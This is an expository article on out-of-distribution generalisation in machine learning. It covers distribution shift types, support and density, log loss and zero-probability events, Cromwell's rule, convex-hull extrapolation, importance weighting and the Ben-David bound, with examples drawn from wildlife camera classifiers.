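# Out-of-distribution generalisation: unseen inputs, zero-probability inputs and how models fail on them

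## Training data, learned models and distribution shift

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine learning model to give good answers on data from a different source than its training data. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit a set of training examples. In standard theory and most standard tests, later inputs come from the same source as those examples. In practice the source often changes, for example when a hospital buys a scanner from another maker or a summer is hotter than any on record. Researchers call any such change a distribution shift.

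Biologists photograph wildlife with cameras triggered by heat or motion, which produce far more pictures than anyone wants to sort by hand. In *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms*, Tabak, Norouzzadeh and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on photographs from 18 studies in ten US states. It assigns each picture to one of 58 species or groups of species, or marks it as empty. It was right on 96.8% of a randomly withheld tenth of the photographs, and on 91.3% of photographs from Saskatchewan in Canada, none of which were used in training. But on three other collections from within the United States, it was right only 56.2%, 50.7% and 36.3% of the time. Whether photographs came from the same country as the training data was evidently a poor guide to the classifier's accuracy.

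### P, S, Q and D

The training distribution, P, is the process that supplies the training examples, including everything it could have produced but did not. For a set of American wildlife photographs, P depends on the animals and also on the choice of sites, the cameras, the seasons and how the researchers sorted the images. Cattle made up 51% of the 6.3 million photographs that Tabak and colleagues started with. The researchers capped the number of photographs per species and location at 100,000, which reduced cattle to about a tenth of the training images. P has this adjusted mix of animals, which may not match any real landscape.

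The training sample, S, is the finite set of examples drawn from P, here about 2.7 million photographs. If the same cameras had run in a different week under the same rules, S would have been different but P would have been the same. A photograph of a lynx passing one particular camera in fog may be missing from S just by chance.

The learned distribution, Q, is the set of probabilities that the fitted model assigns, which may differ from the true ones. A classifier assigns a probability, written Q(y | x), to each answer y given an input x. For a picture x, it might give 0.8 to coyote, 0.15 to wolf and 0.05 to all other answers combined. Other models, including language models, assign probabilities to the inputs themselves, written Q(x).

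The deployment distribution, D, is the distribution of inputs the model receives in use. For the American classifier in Canada, D is the distribution of images from the Saskatchewan cameras. A developer can inspect S and Q directly but can learn about P only through S, and the inputs from D often don't exist yet.

These terms explain part of the puzzle. The withheld tenth of the photographs was chosen at random, so it comes from the same cameras as the training photographs, and the 96.8% figure measures the classifier's performance on P. The other four figures measure its performance on four different D's, and the foreign one need not be the furthest from P.

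### Support and density

Photographs can be placed on a line by their average brightness, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Suppose the training cameras work only by day, so P produces only photographs with brightness between 0.4 and 0.9. That interval is the support of P, the region to which it gives positive probability. A brightness of 0.62 may be absent from S and still lie inside the support. Photographs from a night camera with a brightness of 0.1 lie outside it.

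We can draw a curve above the line so that the area under it over any stretch of the line is the probability that a photograph lands in that stretch. The height of the curve is the density, which is probability per unit of length (or of volume, when an input has many dimensions). If photographs from P are spread evenly over the interval, which is 0.5 long, the height must be 2 for the area to be 1, so a density, unlike a probability, can be greater than 1.

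A high density at a point does not make its neighbourhood probable, because the probability also depends on the neighbourhood's width. If one faulty camera supplies 1% of all photographs, all with brightnesses between 0.7000 and 0.7001, the density in that range is about 100, some fifty times the density anywhere else, yet 99% of photographs fall outside it. Under a smooth density curve, any single exact value has probability zero, even in the middle of the support. For continuous data, a point therefore belongs to the support if every interval around it, however narrow, has nonzero probability.

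### Fitting a model by its average loss

Training requires a numerical measure of how bad an answer is. For probabilities, the common choice is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.105 if the model gave the right species a probability of 0.9, 0.693 if it gave 0.5, 4.605 if it gave 0.01, and infinite if it gave zero.

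A single confident error can greatly increase a model's average log loss. If a model assigns the correct species probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 on three photographs, its average loss is 1.61 (using natural logarithms). A model that assigns the correct species a probability of 0.5 each time has an average loss of only 0.69.

Log loss also rewards accurate probabilities more than overconfident ones. Suppose that 70% of the pictures of some blurry kind show deer and the rest show elk. A model that gives deer a probability of 0.7 on all of them has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives 0.9 averages 0.76, and one that gives 0.5 averages 0.69. Giving the true frequency minimises the average loss, which is why a model fitted with log loss can be read as an estimate of probabilities.

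Fitting adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average of this loss over S. Programmers usually call this average cross-entropy, and reducing it remains ordinary practice. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) describes DeepFaune-SSA, a classifier of 33 kinds of African animal. Its developers fitted it this way to 52,292 photographs, with a small adjustment to discourage extreme confidence. Every term in the average comes from a photograph in S, so training constrains the model's behaviour on other inputs only indirectly.

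### Why the guarantees assume one distribution

We expect a model with a low loss on S to give good answers on new inputs because we assume that the training examples and the later inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution. Textbooks call this the IID (independent and identically distributed) assumption. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* says that the assumption is strong, but that "we would be dead in the water" without some assumption of this sort.

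The reasoning behind the guarantees is short. Suppose that a rule for naming animals is wrong on more than 1% of what P produces. The chance that 1,000 independent draws from P all miss its mistakes is at most 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. So a rule that gets all 1,000 right is very probably wrong on less than 1% of P. A learning algorithm chooses among many rules, and one of them might pass by luck, so the full theorem asks for more examples when the choice is wider. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, restate the classic version, which dates from the 1980s. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits the sample perfectly errs on at most a fraction ε of new draws, provided that the number of examples m satisfies

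m ≥ (C · d / ε) · log(1 / (δε)).

Here C is a constant, and d is the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the available rules can label in every possible way. The theorem assumes that one of the available rules is the true one.

The sample can expose a mistake only if the inputs on which the rule makes it have nonzero probability under P. Aaronson and colleagues show that when later inputs come from D instead, the theorem still holds with ερ in place of ε. Here ρ is the smallest ratio of an event's probability under P to its probability under D, among events with probability at least ε under D. If night photographs are 1% of P and half of D, and day and night pictures otherwise look as before, ρ is 0.02 and the classifier needs a little over fifty times as many examples for the same guarantee. If P contains no night photographs, ρ is zero and no number of examples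 suffices.

Even within P, the theorem typically can't account for the success of modern neural networks because, as Aaronson and colleagues note, d is far too large and the sample far too small. Developers instead use withheld test photographs, which give a reliable estimate of accuracy without any theorem about d. But that estimate applies only to the distribution that supplied the photographs. Every method needs some link between P and D. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) states that any claim that a model will generalise must restrict the kind and degree of shift.

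### Covariate, label and concept shift

Researchers usually state such a restriction by specifying which part of the distribution changes and which stays the same. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found half a dozen names in use for dataset shift and conflicting definitions of its types. They proposed a set of definitions that is still a good place to start.

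In **covariate shift** the inputs change while the relation between input and answer, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, a deer photographed at night is still a deer. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, came close to isolating this case. They trained a classifier on photographs from ten camera locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on photographs taken at the same locations on other days and at nine new locations in the same region. The error rate was 19% at the original locations and 41% at the new ones. The species were the same and their overall mix was similar, so a change in the mix probably doesn't explain the difference.

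Such classifiers likely fail partly because they learn to associate a species with the backgrounds, vegetation and lighting of particular cameras. This is the common explanation, and *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) repeats it. But when Beery and colleagues cropped the photographs to the animal, which removes most of the background, the error still rose from 8% to 20%, so much of the difference between cameras evidently remains in the cropped images.

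Covariate shift can also lower accuracy when the model has no fault. In a one-dimensional example from Moreno-Torres and colleagues, the answer is almost certain for inputs far from zero and doubtful for inputs near it. Training inputs cluster around −2 and 2, where the less likely answer is right about once in 22,000 cases. Later inputs cluster around −1 and 1, where it is right about once in 150, so even a perfect Q would make more mistakes on them.

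In **label shift**, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, the frequencies of the answers change but the pictures belonging to each answer look the same as before. The cap on cattle creates this shift by design if the classifier is then used on a ranch. Suppose a certain dark shape is three times as likely to appear in a photograph of a deer as in one of a cow. If deer and cows were equally common in training, the right probability for deer is 75%. On a ranch with nine cows to each deer, it is 25% for the same picture, so a model that keeps its old answer will report deer when a cow is more likely.

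In **concept shift**, the inputs stay the same but the correct answers change. The American classifier has separate classes for elk and moose. In British English, "elk" means the animal Americans call a moose, so if British biologists relabel the same photographs, the correct answer changes for thousands of them.

Real shifts usually mix several kinds of change. In *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets for studying shift, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) note that wildlife cameras differ in illumination, colour, camera angle, background and vegetation, and also in how often each animal appears. They find it more useful to treat each camera as its own distribution and P as a weighted mixture of them. D may reweight the cameras already in P, or it may consist of new cameras. This matters for the guarantees above because reweighting keeps D inside the support of P, while data from a new camera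 may fall outside it.

The terminology is not settled either. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use "covariate shift" only for problems in which the input causes the answer, as when a customer's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. An animal causes its photograph, so by their rule an animal classifier could never undergo covariate shift. Later writers ignore this rule. For example, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) applies the term to a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses "concept shift" for the appearance of new classes, such as an elephant shown to the American classifier.

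The definition of concept shift compares the right answer for x under P with the right answer for the same x under D, but the first has no value when x lies outside the support of P. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the definition fails when the supports do not match. They replace it with one that uses optimal transport, a method for pairing the points of one distribution with points of another while minimising a measure of the total distance between them.

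### Three tasks under one name

"Out-of-distribution" has competing definitions, and it also serves as a label for three different jobs.

One goal is to predict well on shifted data, for example by naming the deer in the night photograph. This is out-of-distribution generalisation in the strict sense, and it is measured by the loss or accuracy on D.

Another approach, called out-of-distribution detection, is to recognise unfamiliar inputs so that the system can decline to answer or call a person. According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most researchers use the term to mean detecting new classes, though some also want to detect familiar classes under changed conditions. Detection is the only useful response to the elephant, because the American classifier has no elephant class and any species it named would be wrong. A warning about the deer at night may be a nuisance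 if the classifier would have identified it correctly. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) makes the same distinction between inputs that are foreign to the training data and inputs that a given model gets wrong.

A system's ranking can depend on which of these jobs is tested. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* compares DeepFaune-SSA with SpeciesNet, a classifier with more than 2,000 labels, on photographs from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi that DeepFaune-SSA had not trained on. DeepFaune-SSA named the species correctly in 90.1% of the photographs and SpeciesNet in 53.0%. But when SpeciesNet is uncertain it gives a broader label, such as "bovidae family" for a buffalo, and the comparison counted every broader label as an error because it would not trigger an alert for a particular species. When SpeciesNet did name a species, it was right 93.6% of the time,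 and its broader labels were right about four times as often as they were wrong. SpeciesNet is therefore a poor system for someone who wants rhinoceros alerts, but someone who mainly wants to avoid false records would find it much better than its 53.0% score would lead them to expect.

The remaining task is to assign correct probabilities to unusual inputs and events. A park manager may want to know the chance that next month's photographs will include a species that no camera there has ever recorded. The model must estimate this chance in advance, and the estimate should be small but probably not zero. Classifying animals correctly doesn't provide that estimate, and neither does detecting a new species once it appears. If the model assigns the event zero probability and the species appears, its log loss is infinite.

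## Never observed, impossible and given zero probability

A species may be missing from a park's photographs because it is rare and the cameras happened to miss it, or because it doesn't live there. Either way, it is absent from the training sample S. The distribution P gives the rare species a small probability and the absent one zero, but the fitted model Q can give either species a positive probability or zero. An input missing from S therefore falls into one of four cases, depending on whether P and Q each give it a positive probability or zero.

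| | Q is positive | Q is zero |
|---|---|---|
| **P is positive** | possible, and the model allows it | possible, but the model excludes it |
| **P is zero** | impossible, but the model allows it | impossible, and the model excludes it |

### Four cases in a small language model

Suppose a wildlife station records sightings on a form with menus for the animal (deer or fox), the verb (crossed or watched) and the place (road or river). The form turns each entry into one of eight possible sentences, each with a probability of 1/8. The training sample contains only two of them, "the deer crossed the road" and "the fox watched the river".

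The model is a bigram model, which sets the probability of each word by counting how often it followed the previous word in S. "The" occurs four times, once before each of "deer", "fox", "road" and "river", so each of these has a probability of 1/4 after "the". Every other word has only one continuation in S, which gets a probability of 1. For "road" and "river", that continuation is the end of the sentence.

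"The deer crossed the river" is not in S, but its probability under Q is 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/16. Both training sentences have the same probability, so Q does not distinguish the new sentence from them. Almost any long sentence in tomorrow's newspaper is likewise unseen but has nonzero probability.

"The fox crossed the river" is just as likely under P. But "crossed" never follows "fox" in S, so Q gives that step, and therefore the whole sentence, probability zero. Q does the same to every sentence in which a fox crosses or a deer watches, which excludes four of the eight sentences the form produces.

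Q also allows strings that the form cannot produce. The fragment "the road" has a probability of 1/4, four times that of a real sentence, and "the deer crossed the deer crossed the river" has a probability of 1/64. After each "the", the next word has an even chance of being a place, which ends the sentence. Q therefore gives half of its probability to two-word fragments, a quarter to sentences that are too long, and only a quarter to sentences the form can produce.

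"The fox crossed the bridge" has probability zero under both P and Q because the form's menu doesn't include a bridge. That exclusion is correct until somebody builds a footbridge and the station adds it to the form. The deployment distribution D then gives the sentence a positive probability, so Q is wrong about it even though neither P nor Q has changed. *Dataset Shifts*, an introductory essay, counts this as dataset shift, along with changes that only alter the probabilities of events that were already possible, such as a good year for foxes.

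Log loss penalises a model far more for ruling out a sentence that then occurs than for giving probability to impossible strings. If a model puts a fraction w of its probability on impossible strings but is otherwise right, its log loss on each real sentence rises by −ln(1 − w), which is 0.01 when w is 1% and only 1.39 when w is three quarters. If it gives zero probability to a sentence that then occurs, its log loss is infinite. For someone who wants the model to write sentences, though, the probability on impossible strings is the more visible fault. With w at three quarters, three quarters of the output would be nonsense, while a reader might take a while to notice that the model never writes about a fox crossing anything.

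### The chance of a new record

Suppose the station has also recorded the hottest temperature of each year for 43 years, and the highest is 41.2 °C. The simplest Q is the empirical distribution, which gives each of the 43 readings a probability of 1/43 and every other value zero. Under this Q, the probability that next year's hottest temperature exceeds 41.2 °C is zero.

The weak assumption that the yearly maxima are exchangeable is enough to show that this is wrong. Exchangeable means that every ordering of the same values is equally likely, as it is for independent draws from a single P. The highest of the 43 past values and next year's value is then equally likely to fall in any of the 44 years, so next year has the highest value with probability 1/44, or about 2.3%. In general, the chance that next year breaks an n-year record is 1/(n + 1), as long as ties are negligibly rare. The shape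 of the distribution doesn't matter, except that it must allow a higher value.

The same argument gives a chance of k/(n + k) for at least one new record in the next k years. After 43 years of data, that is 19% for the next ten years and 50% for the next 43, so anyone who relied on the empirical distribution would have a good chance of seeing it fail during their career.

The 2.3% is an average over all the histories the process might have produced. If 41.2 °C is five degrees above the second-highest value, the chance of beating it is probably lower than 2.3%. The formula doesn't predict how large a new record would be. It also fails in a warming climate, where later years are more likely to be the hottest, so forecasts of actual weather records need more than a count of years.

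### Infinite loss and Cromwell's rule

If a model gives zero probability to an event that occurs, its average log loss is infinite, however many other predictions the average includes. A model that predicts 999,999 events very well and gives zero probability to the next one therefore has the same average log loss as a model that gives zero probability to every event that occurs.

Reserving a small probability for unexpected events adds little loss by comparison. Suppose a model assigns a probability of one in a million to an event absent from its training data. Its loss on every other event rises by about 0.000001. If the event then happens once in a million trials, the loss on that trial is 13.8, which adds 0.000014 to the average. Methods for choosing how much probability to reserve are called smoothing.

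Most neural networks don't assign probabilities of exactly zero, because the softmax, which turns their outputs into probabilities, is always positive apart from rounding. They can still give a possible event a probability of 10⁻³⁰. The loss is then 69, which is finite but large enough to badly distort the result of a short test.

A zero also prevents learning. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis H after some evidence E:

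Pr(H | E) = Pr(E | H) · Pr(H) / Pr(E).

If Pr(H) is zero, the right-hand side is zero whatever the evidence, provided that Pr(E) is not also zero. Suppose one ranger thinks the probability that wolverines live in the park is one in a million, and another thinks it is zero. They then receive several blurry photographs, each 100 times as likely if wolverines live there as if they don't. The photographs are independent of each other given whether wolverines live there. Three photographs multiply the first ranger's odds by a million, which raises the probability to one half, and five raise it above 99.9%. The second ranger's probability stays at zero however many photographs arrive.

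The statistician Dennis Lindley named the remedy Cromwell's rule, under which no hypothesis should have a probability of 0 or 1 unless logic alone settles it. The name comes from Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland's General Assembly to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". In Lindley's example, we should leave a little probability that the moon is made of green cheese, because a probability of zero would stay at zero even if astronauts returned with samples of the cheese.

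The problem is worse when every hypothesis under consideration gives the evidence a probability of zero, because Pr(E) is then also zero and Bayes' theorem requires dividing zero by zero. A Bayesian whose hypotheses all exclude the word "bridge" cannot validly update when that word appears. The American wildlife classifier, which has no elephant class, can likewise only give elephants a probability of zero.

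### Points and regions in continuous data

Cromwell's rule cannot apply to the exact values of a continuous quantity, because each has probability zero under a smooth density. Bayesians update with densities instead. In the four cases, "P is zero" has to mean that the point lies outside the support.

However, the support can be too wide a boundary. The density of a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, never reaches zero, so its support is the entire real line. The support includes a value ten standard deviations above the mean, even though the probability of drawing a value at least that high is less than one in 10²³.

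Researchers therefore use looser terms. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026) tests diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, on two-dimensional Gaussians. In one test, a training distribution has variance 1 in one direction and 10 in the other, and the model has to generate a distribution with variance 1 in both. The paper describes this target as within the "effective training support", and ordinary denoising reproduces it accurately. The paper needs the word "effective" because the formal support of such a Gaussian includes every point of the plane, so no target in the plane could fall outside it.

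A reasonable definition of effective support depends on the sample size. If a region has probability p under P, the chance that m independent examples all miss it is (1 − p)^m. With a million examples, the chance of missing a region is about 0.005% if its probability is one in 100,000, 37% if it is one in a million, and 99.9% if it is one in a billion. The effective support therefore has no sharp boundary, and it expands as the sample grows.

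### Test points outside the convex hull

Another way to draw a border around the sample uses geometry alone. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. On a flat sheet, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points, and on a line, it is the interval from the lowest point to the highest. Many authors call a prediction interpolation if its input lies inside the hull and extrapolation if its input lies outside.

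For the 43 yearly temperatures, extrapolation is rare. Next year's value falls outside the hull if it is a new high or a new low, which has a probability of 2/44, or 4.5%. With many dimensions it becomes the rule. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, start from a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988. Draw N points evenly from a ball in d dimensions, then draw one more. As d grows, the new point almost certainly lies inside the hull of the others if N is greater than

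2^(d/2) / d

and almost certainly outside if N is smaller. As a rough guide, 100 dimensions call for about 11 trillion points. A colour photograph of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions.

This is because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. The outermost 1% of the radius holds 3% of the volume in three dimensions and 63% in 100 dimensions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already used this fact to argue that generalising in high dimensions requires extrapolation even when training and test data come from the same distribution.

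Real images are not spread evenly through a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested three standard collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small photographs) and ImageNet (larger ones). The share of test images inside the training hull fell exponentially as they included more pixels, and was negligible long before they reached whole images. They then passed the images through ResNet18, a network trained on ImageNet, which turns each image into 512 numbers. With ten of those numbers, 90% of the ImageNet test images were inside the hull. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30.

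Even if images vary in only a few ways, they can still have this problem. Balestriero and colleagues show that it depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the data, not the dimension of the curved shape on which the data lie. For example, a single number, the angle, fixes each point on a circle, but a new point always lies outside the polygon formed by the earlier ones, even after a billion of them.

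Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes the conclusion that networks extrapolate. He compressed the activity of a network's last hidden layer with an autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild its input from a short description. In this compressed space, most test points lay inside the training hull. However, *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that image classification still requires significant extrapolation in a 64-dimensional feature space.

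The choice of coordinates probably explains much of the disagreement, and compressing the data can itself change whether a point appears to lie inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues took the corners of a many-dimensional cube, each of which lies outside the hull of the rest, and reduced them to two dimensions with eight popular methods. Many corners then appeared to lie among the others. This doesn't refute Bonnasse-Gahot, since the compressed space may be the one that matters for the network. Both sides conclude that hull membership is probably not the relevant criterion for how well a network generalises.

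The hull also doesn't reliably show which inputs P can produce. The centre of the circle lies inside the hull, although P never produces it. Averaging two wildlife photographs pixel by pixel gives a double exposure that is inside the hull but unlike anything from the cameras. Nearly all the ordinary test photographs, which do come from P, are outside the hull.

### A game stage that random play never reaches

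An input can be in the support of a distribution but so unlikely that it will almost certainly be missing from the training data. A commenter on Zack M. Davis's *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), a LessWrong essay about images that fool classifiers, gave an example. Suppose P consists of twenty-minute runs of a video game in which the player presses buttons at random. The chance of getting past the first minor boss can easily be less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If a model is trained on a million such runs and none of them gets past the boss, it is unclear whether a run that reaches the next stage should count as out of distribution, even though it has nonzero probability under P.

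The commenter saw a case for either answer. The run belongs to the process the model was supposed to learn. But the model has only seen runs that ended earlier, so in effect it has learned a different distribution, one without the second stage.

The example came from an argument about whether a model that has learned how runs and scores go together would produce skilled play if a user asked it for a run with a very high score. The commenter thought this would work in theory, because a perfect copy of P contains the winning runs, but fail in practice, because the model would never learn that part of P from random samples. Another participant thought it would fail in theory too, because theorems about fitted models rely on having many examples near the input in question, and an event this rare has almost no effect on the loss.

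The arithmetic supports the second participant's point about the loss. Suppose the second stage has a true probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and the model gives it 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. This contributes 10⁻¹⁰⁰ × 2,303, or about 2 × 10⁻⁹⁷, to the average loss under P, which is too small for any training procedure to detect. An exact zero would make the true average infinite, but it would still go undetected because the chance that a million runs include the event is about 10⁻⁹⁴.

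Whether the second stage counts as in the distribution depends on why we ask. By the definition of support it does, and a model that gives it zero probability is mistaken about P. But for someone who will use the model on the runs of skilled players, it makes no practical difference whether the stage's probability under P is tiny or exactly zero. If those players always reach the second stage, the guarantee that Aaronson and colleagues proved for shifted data requires about a googol times as many examples as it would without the shift. Nobody can collect that many, and if the probability were exactly zero, no number would be enough.

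### Twelve sixes in a row

An improbable outcome can still come from the expected process. With a fair die, every sequence of twelve rolls has the same probability, about 1 in 2.2 billion, so twelve sixes must look suspicious for some reason other than the probability of that sequence.

If a die is loaded to land on six 58% of the time and on each other face 8.4% of the time, the most likely sequence of twelve rolls is twelve sixes, with a probability of about 1 in 690. A particular sequence with seven sixes and five other numbers has a probability of only about 1 in 11 million, but there are about 2.5 million such sequences, and their combined probability is 23%. Most of the probability lies in sequences that are individually less likely than the most likely one, which is the idea behind what information theorists call the typical set.

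Still, the other gamblers would be right to be suspicious of twelve sixes in a row. Suppose there is a prior chance of 1 in 1,000 that the player has swapped in a die that always lands on six. By Bayes' theorem, four sixes in a row raise the probability of a swap to 56%, and twelve raise it above 99.9999%. The suspicion is justified because the sequence is far more probable with the swapped die than with a fair one. A gambler who gave the swap a prior probability of zero would never become suspicious.

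The comparison also requires some idea of what the other process would produce. If a cheat used a die that lands on six 60% of the time, twelve rolls of it would look normal for the house, and nobody could tell from the rolls that they came from another process.

### Definitions for different purposes

Researchers commonly define out-of-distribution data as data from a distribution that differs from the training distribution. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, 2023) starts from the condition that the two densities over images differ, then separates cases by what happens to P(y | x). Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, object to defining the term by difference in distribution. They warn that the term's ambiguity may lead people to believe they have made progress on out-of-distribution data when the progress holds only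 in limited cases.

The objection is strong. Under the broad definition, a camera's photographs are out-of-distribution data if the share showing cattle rises from 10% to 11%, and also if every photograph becomes television static. A method that copes with the extra cattle may be useless on the static. The definition is also awkward for single inputs, because one cow photograph could have come from either the 10% mix or the 11% mix.

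Farquhar and Gal divide "out-of-distribution" into four types: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. Going by the names, if the training data were wildlife photographs, blurred copies of them would be a transformed distribution and photographs from a neighbouring park a related one. A complement distribution would contain what the training distribution leaves out, such as elephants, and computer-generated animals would be a synthetic one. Farquhar and Gal also provide a template for stating which shifts a piece of work covers. This seems more useful than another attempt at a single definition, because people use the term for several legitimate purposes.

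A test of whether a model can recombine what it has learned should use combinations missing from S. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (2025) does this for image generators, and calls a combination of concepts out-of-distribution if the training set does not contain it. The combination is "compositionally" out-of-distribution if each concept occurs in the same position somewhere in the training set. It is "positionally" out-of-distribution if at least one concept does not, but the training set has the same concepts in another order. On the station's form, "the deer crossed the river" would be compositionally out-of-distribution, although P produces it an eighth of the time, and "the road crossed the deer" would be positionally out-of-distribution. The definition doesn't separate possible combinations from impossible ones, and a test of recombination doesn't need that distinction.

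A risk estimate should be based on whether an event can happen under D and how probable it is, rather than on its absence from S. A park manager needs this information to plan for record heat or for a species that no camera has recorded.

A hospital that buys a classifier wants to know instead whether the accuracy measured elsewhere will hold on its own scanners. Comparing D with P is right for this purpose, as long as the seller specifies the kind and size of the difference. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) lists scans from different hospitals, roads in different cities and speech in different accents as shifts that models should be robust to.

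Detecting fraud or a broken sensor does require judging what produced the data. As in the dice example, one way is to compare how well the normal process and a specific alternative predict the data.

If a drone's vision system misreads an ordinary-looking field as a safe landing site, it endangers the people below even if the image came from P. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* therefore proposes that safety monitors look for inputs on which the model errs, an approach it calls out-of-model-scope detection. Its experiments on popular datasets found that a monitor could score very well at detecting out-of-distribution data and still give a false impression of safety. Ranking monitors by that score also failed to identify the one that was best at catching the model's errors.

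## What training leaves undetermined outside its data

A photograph that P can never produce has no effect on a model's expected training loss, whatever answer the model would give for it. That loss is an average over everything P can produce,

L_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P,

where f(x) is the model's answer for input x, and ℓ measures how bad that answer is when the truth is y. If two models give the same answers throughout the support of P, every term in the average is the same for both, so their expected losses are equal. They may still disagree about every input outside the support. Collecting more data from P doesn't help, since the two models would tie even on an infinite sample.

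Aaronson and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier of cats and dogs whose training photographs all happen to have a red top-left pixel. One rule labels the animal correctly whatever the pixel's colour. Another labels it correctly when the pixel is red and incorrectly when it is yellow. Both rules are perfect on P. Nobody seriously expects a working classifier to learn the second, so something other than the loss must determine which rule it learns.

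### Regions that P rarely reaches

Expected loss constrains a model only slightly more on a region of tiny positive probability than on one of probability zero. Let A be a region with probability p under P, and let the loss on a single input be at most M. The region then contributes at most pM to the expected loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, a model that is wrong on every input in a one-in-a-million region has an error rate only 0.0001 percentage points higher than an otherwise identical model that is right on all of them.

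The same inequality limits what we can conclude from a good average score. If a model's expected loss is within ε of the lowest possible, its average excess loss inside A is at most ε/p. When ε is 0.001, the excess error rate is at most 1% in a region that makes up a tenth of P, and at most 10% in one that makes up a hundredth. For a region that makes up a thousandth of P, the limit is 100%, so the average score provides no guarantee there.

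Log loss is unbounded, so a rare region can add a lot to the true average loss if the model assigns almost no probability to what happens there. But training can reduce that loss only if the sample contains an example from the region, and random play in the previous section's video game would almost never produce one from the second stage.

### Reweighting the training examples

If we know how D differs from P, we can sometimes correct for the difference by importance weighting. The method assumes covariate shift, so that P(y | x) also holds under D. Write ℓ(x) for the model's average loss on input x over the answers that x can have. For discrete inputs, the expected loss under D is

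L_D(f) = Σ D(x) ℓ(x) = Σ P(x) · [D(x) / P(x)] · ℓ(x).

The last expression is an average over P, so we can estimate it from the training examples by multiplying the loss on each one by D(x)/P(x) and taking the mean. For continuous inputs, densities replace the probabilities. If night photographs are 1% of P and half of D, each night photograph gets a weight of 50 and each day photograph a weight of about 0.5.

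The derivation divides by P(x), so it holds only if P(x) is positive wherever D(x) is. Suppose the training cameras never work at night and half of D is night photographs. Each day photograph gets a weight of 0.5, and the night half of the loss drops out of the sum. A model that is perfect by day and always wrong at night would have an estimated error of zero and a true error of 50%. More generally, Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) state in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* that assuming covariate shift is sufficient only if the support of the later inputs lies inside the support of the training inputs, and that otherwise predictions "can be arbitrarily wrong".

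Weights can also be too large to be useful. Suppose that night photographs are 0.1% of P and 90% of D. Each night photograph then has a weight of 900, and each day photograph about 0.1. If a sample of 1,000 contains one night photograph, that photograph has 90% of the total weight. Statisticians often measure the effective size of a weighted sample by (Σw)²/Σw², which is about 1.2 here.

Suppose the classifier is always right on day photographs and wrong on 30% of night photographs, so that its true error under D is 27%. In 74% of samples, no night photograph is misclassified and the estimated error is zero. In 22%, one is misclassified and the estimate is 90%, and in 3%, two are misclassified and the estimate is an impossible 180%. The estimates average 27% over many samples, but no single estimate is close to that. Dividing by the sum of the weights would prevent impossible values, but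 the result would still depend on one or two photographs.

Weighting the training examples may not even change the fitted model. A sufficiently flexible network can reach the lowest possible loss on every example. If it does, it also minimises every weighted average of those losses, so the weights provide no basis for choosing between it and another network that fits the examples equally well.

### The Ben-David bound

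Developers often have plenty of labelled examples from P and only unlabelled inputs from D. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied this situation, and much of the later theory starts from their bound. Leaving out the terms for finite samples, it states that for any rule h that the learner might choose,

err_D(h) ≤ err_P(h) + Δ + λ.

Here err_P(h) and err_D(h) are the rule's error rates under P and D. The term Δ measures how much the inputs differ between P and D by comparing how often the available rules disagree with each other. Any two rules disagree on some fraction of inputs under P and some fraction under D, and Δ is the largest difference between these fractions over all pairs of available rules. It is half the HΔH-divergence. The term λ is the best joint error, the lowest value of err_P + err_D that any single available rule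 achieves.

To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that achieves λ. Wherever h is wrong under D, either h* is wrong too or the two rules disagree, so err_D(h) is at most err_D(h*) plus their rate of disagreement under D. That rate is at most Δ higher than their rate of disagreement under P. Under P they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most err_P(h) + err_P(h*). Adding these terms gives the bound, since err_P(h*) + err_D(h*) is λ. If h errs on 4% of P, Δ is 10% and λ is 5%, then h errs on at most 19% of D.

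The actual error may be far below this limit, and the limit may be too high to be informative. In the red-pixel example, the two rules never disagree under P and always disagree under D, so Δ is 100% and any error rate satisfies the bound. Aaronson and colleagues call the requirement of a small divergence "overly strong" and think practical cases virtually never meet it.

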